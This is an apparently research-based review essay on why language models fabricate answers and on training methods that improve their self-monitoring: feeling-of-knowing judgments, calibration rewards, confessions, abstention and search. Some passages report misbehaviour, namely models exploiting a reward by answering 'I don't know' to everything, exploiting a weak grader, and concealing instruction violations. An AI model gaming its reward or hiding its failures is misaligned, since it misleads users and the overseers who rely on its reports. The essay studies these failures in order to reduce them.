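An assistant that invents an answer to please a user looks like the patient in Bonhoeffer's gap-filling hypothesis, who invents one out of embarrassment. The assistant's motive would be reward, which might be a score from a reward model, a satisfied customer or a point on a benchmark.

However, a motive such as embarrassment would influence a patient at the moment of speaking, whereas reward changes a model's weights during training and is usually absent when the model answers a user. The model may simply have learned a habit that earned reward. Training could also give a model something more like a goal, which it would pursue by different means in new situations, but none of these experiments tested for that.

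The clinical evidence also weakens the comparison, because tests of confabulating patients found little sign of a general urge to fill gaps. After training, the shopping assistant usually claimed that a product had a feature when it had no information about that feature. This is closer to Bonhoeffer's description than the patients' behavior was.

Motive may shape what patients say without causing the underlying failure. Similarly, training with reward can make a model fabricate more or less often, but base models fabricate without that training.

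A low threshold for answering does not seem to be the patients' main problem either, since Triviño and colleagues' treatment reduced confabulations without increasing the number of questions patients left unanswered. A model whose threshold has dropped is more like a healthy student taking an exam. Kalai and colleagues note that some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers and told students so in advance. A student who guesses when there is no penalty can leave the same question blank when there is one, because the penalty does not change the student's sense of what they know.

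## Training and interventions that strengthen monitoring

Developers can try to reduce fabrication by improving a model's judgment of what it knows, the confidence it reports, or its decision to answer, abstain or search. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others. Any gain may also disappear on unfamiliar topics or after later training, and it may not extend to errors the model repeats with confidence.

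### New facts and outdated judgments

Developers often fine-tune a finished model to teach it new facts. This changes which questions it can answer, so its judgment of what it knows ought to change too. To test whether it does, Fu and colleagues asked models, "Can you answer this question correctly?" before they answered. They scored the feeling of knowing as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

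Fu and colleagues first used causal tracing to find where in the model the feeling-of-knowing judgment forms. They scrambled the part of the question that names its subject, which disrupted the judgment, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layers brought it back. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through had the strongest effect. Earlier work on GPT models had located factual recall about a third of the way through. Fu and colleagues conclude that the feeling of knowing is a judgment about the model's knowledge, distinct from recall itself. The strongest effect stayed in the later layers across six versions of the prompt, but this may partly reflect the model preparing to write its reply, which would also happen in later layers.

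They then fine-tuned seven models on the answers to trivia questions and tested them on other questions. Afterwards they trained the updated models to judge which questions they could answer.

| Model | Accuracy gain from new facts (points) | AUROC: original | AUROC: after new facts | AUROC: after judgment training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2 | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6 | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
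| Qwen2.5 3B | 12 | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6 | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4 | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but AUROC fell in six, by as much as 0.22. The falls in the two smallest models mean little, because their judgments were already barely better than chance. In Qwen2.5 3B, however, judgments that had been useful became almost useless as the model learned more.

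Judgment training raised every model's AUROC above its original level and kept most of the gain in accuracy. This worked on questions outside the training set, so the updated models probably still had information about their own reliability that their yes-or-no replies no longer reflected. However, the models may also have learned which kinds of question are hard. Judgment training doesn't always work, as two Llama 2 models stayed at an AUROC of exactly 0.500.

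### Separate training for knowledge and judgment

Fu and colleagues' remedy uses two adapters, which are small sets of added weights that developers can train without changing the rest of the model. One adapter holds the new knowledge and the other makes the judgment. Training has three steps:

1. **Teach the facts with little disturbance.** The model answers each question 32 times. If a response names Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, the researchers change only the name, to Jane Austen, and train the model only on those words. They save copies of the knowledge adapter along the way.
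2. **Train the judgment on every saved copy.** The second adapter learns to predict whether the model can answer each question at each stage. The right judgment may be "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so memorising one label per question doesn't work.
3. **Connect the judgment to the reply.** In reinforcement learning, the model reasons briefly, says whether it can answer, and then either answers or explains why it can't. Saying "yes" and answering correctly earns 2 points, while declining a question it could have answered loses 1. Saying "yes" and giving a wrong answer loses 2 points if the question was beyond the model and 1.5 if it wasn't.

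The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 trivia questions that it had not trained on.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | Said "yes" to questions it got wrong | Said "no" to questions it got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After step 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After step 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After step 3 | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

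Even the gentler way of teaching facts weakened the judgment, and step 2 produced most of the recovery. The finished model still marked 43% of the questions it got wrong as ones it could answer.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts did much worse, lowering accuracy on these questions to 54.6% and AUROC to 0.519. In three later runs with a larger batch size, AUROC averaged 0.627, so the main comparison may exaggerate the harm from ordinary fine-tuning. The method also has little advantage for a model that isn't learning new facts. EliCal, an existing confidence-training method, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model, although it lowered accuracy by five points.

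The trained judgment became less accurate as the model learned more facts, unless it was retrained. Fu and colleagues taught the model three batches of facts, one after another. When they left the judgment adapter unchanged after the first batch, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754, and the model said "yes" to 75% of the questions it answered wrongly, up from 46%. When they retrained the adapter after each batch, AUROC stayed near 0.80 and that share fell to 20%. Developers would therefore need to repeat the judgment training with every update.

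The full method also improved AUROC on three other question sets without further training, from 0.768 to 0.810, 0.665 to 0.733 and 0.597 to 0.644. The first set includes unanswerable questions, and much of the change on it was a lower threshold for saying "yes". The model said "yes" to 77% of the questions it got right, up from 39%, but also to 30% of those it got wrong, up from 10%. A developer who mainly wanted fewer fabrications might prefer the original model.

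Confident, consistent errors remained a problem. The researchers collected 1,149 questions that the model got wrong 16 times out of 16. Its feeling-of-knowing score averaged 0.41 when its wrong answers were scattered, but 0.81 on the 31 questions where it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. Yax and colleagues had found the same weakness in other models trained to predict their own accuracy.

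False cues like those that misled Koriat's students also affected the judgment. Adding a related but incorrect sentence before a question raised the average score from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy fell slightly. Adding a related and correct sentence raised the score only to 0.68, although accuracy rose by ten points. Fu and colleagues did not run this test on an untrained model, so the sensitivity may predate the training.

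### Rewarding agreement between two replies

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put each question to a model twice, in separate conversations. In one, the model answered the question. In the other, it said whether it knew the answer. They measured the relationship between the two replies with a version of d′:

type 2 d′ = z(share of right answers with a "yes") − z(share of wrong answers with a "yes")

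A model that says "yes" to 69% of the questions it gets right and 31% of those it gets wrong scores about 1. One that says "yes" equally often in both cases scores 0.

Counting how often the two replies agree would be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash's replies agreed on 90.7% of questions, but it answered 92.7% correctly, so it would have scored higher by saying "yes" every time. Its type 2 d′ was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like AUROC, type 2 d′ does not correct for skill at the task.

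Park and colleagues trained models with an evolution strategy, partly because the reward depends on replies in two separate conversations. They made many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, and scored every copy on both replies. They then moved the original weights towards those of the copies that scored best and repeated the process.

| Answer | Model said it knew | Model said it didn't know |
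|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 points | 1 point |
| Wrong | 0 points | 1 point |

The points for right answers close a loophole. A model rewarded for agreement alone learned to reply "I don't know" to every question and to say that it didn't know the answer. This made its two replies agree almost perfectly but left the model useless.

Training with the full reward raised type 2 d′ in all five open-weight models tested, from a range of 0.04 to 0.64 to a range of 0.89 to 1.02. Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by one percentage point, so higher accuracy does not explain the gain. A common reinforcement learning method raised the same model's type 2 d′ to 0.70.

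The improvement carried over to three other sets of factual questions, although it was small for the largest model on one of them (0.53 to 0.68). Training in English also helped the 1.5B model in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, with gains of 0.14 to 0.21. The model answered fewer than 10% of those questions correctly, so these gains are weak evidence that the training would help in languages in which it knows more.

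In a further test, the researchers taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events and then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Its type 2 d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Park and colleagues argue that familiarity from earlier training can't explain this, since the events never happened. But the model had studied only half of the questions and answers, and afterwards got about half of the questions right, so it could have achieved the higher type 2 d′ by recognising the material it had just studied.

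The model learned the invented facts before the self-knowledge training, so the test does not show whether the improvement would last if the model learned more facts afterwards. Park and colleagues' main scores also combine all wrong answers, so they can't show whether the method detects wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

### Making honest confidence pay

In the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

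reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that states 60% earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if it is right and loses 0.6² = 0.36 if it is wrong. Its average reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 90%, it earns 0.99 or loses 0.81, for an average of only 0.27. In general, if p is the chance of being right,

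expected reward = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance, so any exaggeration or false modesty lowers the average.

| Stated confidence | 30% chance of being right | 60% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | **0.09** | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 0 | **0.36** | 0.72 |
| 90% | −0.27 | 0.27 | **0.81** |
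| 100% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

An honest model also gets a higher average reward for better answers, because p² rises with p, and this protects accuracy. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Some other scoring rules would still favor such answers over some honest ones, even with the point for a right answer. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.07, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

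Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions about short passages, after removing the relevant paragraphs from some of the passages. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
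| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. On the other sets, the model still ranked its answers about as well, but its calibration error was seven times as large, so a user would have to recheck its percentages for each new kind of question. Training on mathematics transferred less well, with an AUROC of 0.60 on other subjects.

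The trained model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, which helped less than the reward did. Without the analysis, calibration error on the passage questions rose only to 0.09. Asking the model trained on right answers alone to write the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this approach by also using the confidence a model states while reasoning.

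The reward heavily penalizes confident errors, subtracting 0.90 points for a wrong answer given with 95% confidence. But a model can lower its confidence in those errors only if something in its activations distinguishes them from its right answers. If nothing does, and 85 out of 100 answers are right, the model scores best by stating 85% confidence in all of them. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their model could still be highly confident in several contradictory answers to the same question. Their main experiments stop after this training, so it is unclear how long the model would keep reporting its confidence honestly if developers then trained it for something else.

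Better calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence better distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Park and colleagues tried a method for reducing calibration error on Qwen2.5 3B. The error fell from 0.733 to 0.021 as the model learned mostly to state lower confidence, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence makes that distinction, rose only from 0.60 to 0.64.

The Brier penalty requires a known right answer, which developers don't have for most conversations. Leng and colleagues offered two methods that train on human preferences instead. One retrains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on the better of two responses and to low confidence on the worse. The other scores each response without its confidence rating and compares the score with a running average. Stating high confidence then raises the reward for an above-average response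 and lowers it for a below-average one. Both methods reduced calibration error compared with ordinary RLHF, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Both still depend on a reward model trained on human preferences, and people may prefer a fluent fabrication to a true answer that is badly written.

### Confessions

A model can also report on its answer after giving it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives an instruction to list what the answer should have done, say whether it did so, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this "confession" only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and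 still keep the reward for its answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, but the counts were wrong. It then admitted in its confession that it had not followed the instruction.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess an average of 4.4% of the time. This figure seems to be a share of all responses, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in a fifth of its responses, for example, it would have concealed 22% of those cases. The tests differed from the training data, which suggests that the habit of confessing transfers. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model with a weak grader. Its answers got worse as it learned to exploit the grader, but its confessions became more accurate.

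Most of the missed cases occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. Confession training gives a model a reason to disclose what it has registered, which could help with errors that come from guessing, but it can't make the model disclose a fabrication that it treats as true. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that confessing to deliberate violations did not transfer to hallucinations. OpenAI says its tests included hallucinations and that the model was very likely to confess overall, but an average across many kinds of misbehaviour could hide a poor result on hallucinations.

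A confession also comes too late to prevent an error, and OpenAI presents the method as a way to reveal problems. The experiment was small, and OpenAI does not yet know whether confessions would stay honest with much more training.

### Teaching models to abstain

The most direct way to reduce fabrication is to train a model to say "I don't know". In one such method, R-Tuning, developers identify which training questions a model can answer and teach it to decline the rest. Park and colleagues applied R-Tuning to the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B. The model's average precision, R-Tuning's own measure of success, rose from 14.7% to 92.8%. But its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 21.2%, either because it declined questions it could have answered or because the training damaged its recall.

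The model correctly said whether it knew the answer on 78.5% of questions. Because it answered 21.2% of them correctly, it would have been right 78.8% of the time by always saying that it didn't know. Its type 2 d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, slightly below the zero that indicates no information about whether its answers were correct. R-Tuning had not trained the model to answer a separate question about its knowledge, so the unfamiliar prompt may partly explain the negative score. In the treatment trial with confabulating patients, by contrast, false answers fell without an increase in unanswered questions.

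The labels used in abstention training also go out of date. Yona and colleagues note that a fixed training example may teach a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it has since learned, or to answer a question about a fact it no longer knows. Fu and colleagues' second step addresses this by updating the labels as the model's knowledge changes.

Even with current labels, a model that abstains must withhold many correct answers if the underlying signal is weak. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 75% of questions correctly and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers, or 390 of the 750 it would get right out of 1,000 questions. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95. The methods they reviewed mostly scored between 0.70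 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

Adjusting the model's activations has the same drawback, since strengthening the "unknown name" feature in Gemma 2 could make it decline questions about famous people too. A better signal reduces this drawback. In Fu and colleagues' test with Qwen3 8B, making the original model more selective barely improved the accuracy of the answers it still gave, but greater selectivity did improve accuracy after the first two steps of their training. The third step moved nearly all the model's scores to 0 or 1, so a developer could no longer choose a useful threshold between them.

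Yona and colleagues recommend that models give uncertain answers with a warning, which keeps the correct answers that abstention would discard. The warning should reflect the model's uncertainty about that answer, because warnings on every answer don't help the user judge which ones to trust. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes one way to train models to do this. Yona and colleagues accept that such warnings will miss confident errors. They call these "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can correct them. That may be too pessimistic, because Tan and colleagues' probes detected consistent errors much better than chance.

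### Uncertainty as a reason to search

A model with a search tool can look up facts when it is unsure, but Yona and colleagues argue that it still needs to monitor its own knowledge. It must decide when to search and whether to trust what it finds. Without a sense of its own uncertainty, it will search for things it already knows, or answer from memory when it should have searched.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a search leads to the correct answer 95% of the time, and we subtract 0.1 points for the delay and expense of searching. Searching is worth 0.85 points on average, so the model should answer from memory only if it is more than 85% likely to be right. A model that states 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time would skip searches it needed. Calibration therefore matters as well as sensitivity, because the model has to compare its confidence with a fixed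 threshold.

Confidence also matters when a model reads search results, because a document that contradicts something the model knows well may be wrong, while the model should probably accept one that contradicts a vague guess. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which search agents lacked awareness of what they knew and searched too often. Standard tests can hide this problem because they score only the final answer, so a model that looks everything up appears as reliable as one that knows when it needs to. Yona and colleagues recommend also penalising agents for needless searches and for trusting sources that conflict with what the agents know.

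Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, so it does not measure how much a stronger signal would improve a search agent's performance. The nearest evidence is Cao and colleagues' classifier, which raised accuracy by using a model's confidence ratings to decide when to retry a problem. Search could also correct a confident, consistent error, because the evidence comes from outside the model. But a model that searches only when unsure will not look up the answers it is wrongly sure of, so a developer would need to check some confident answers too to catch those errors.
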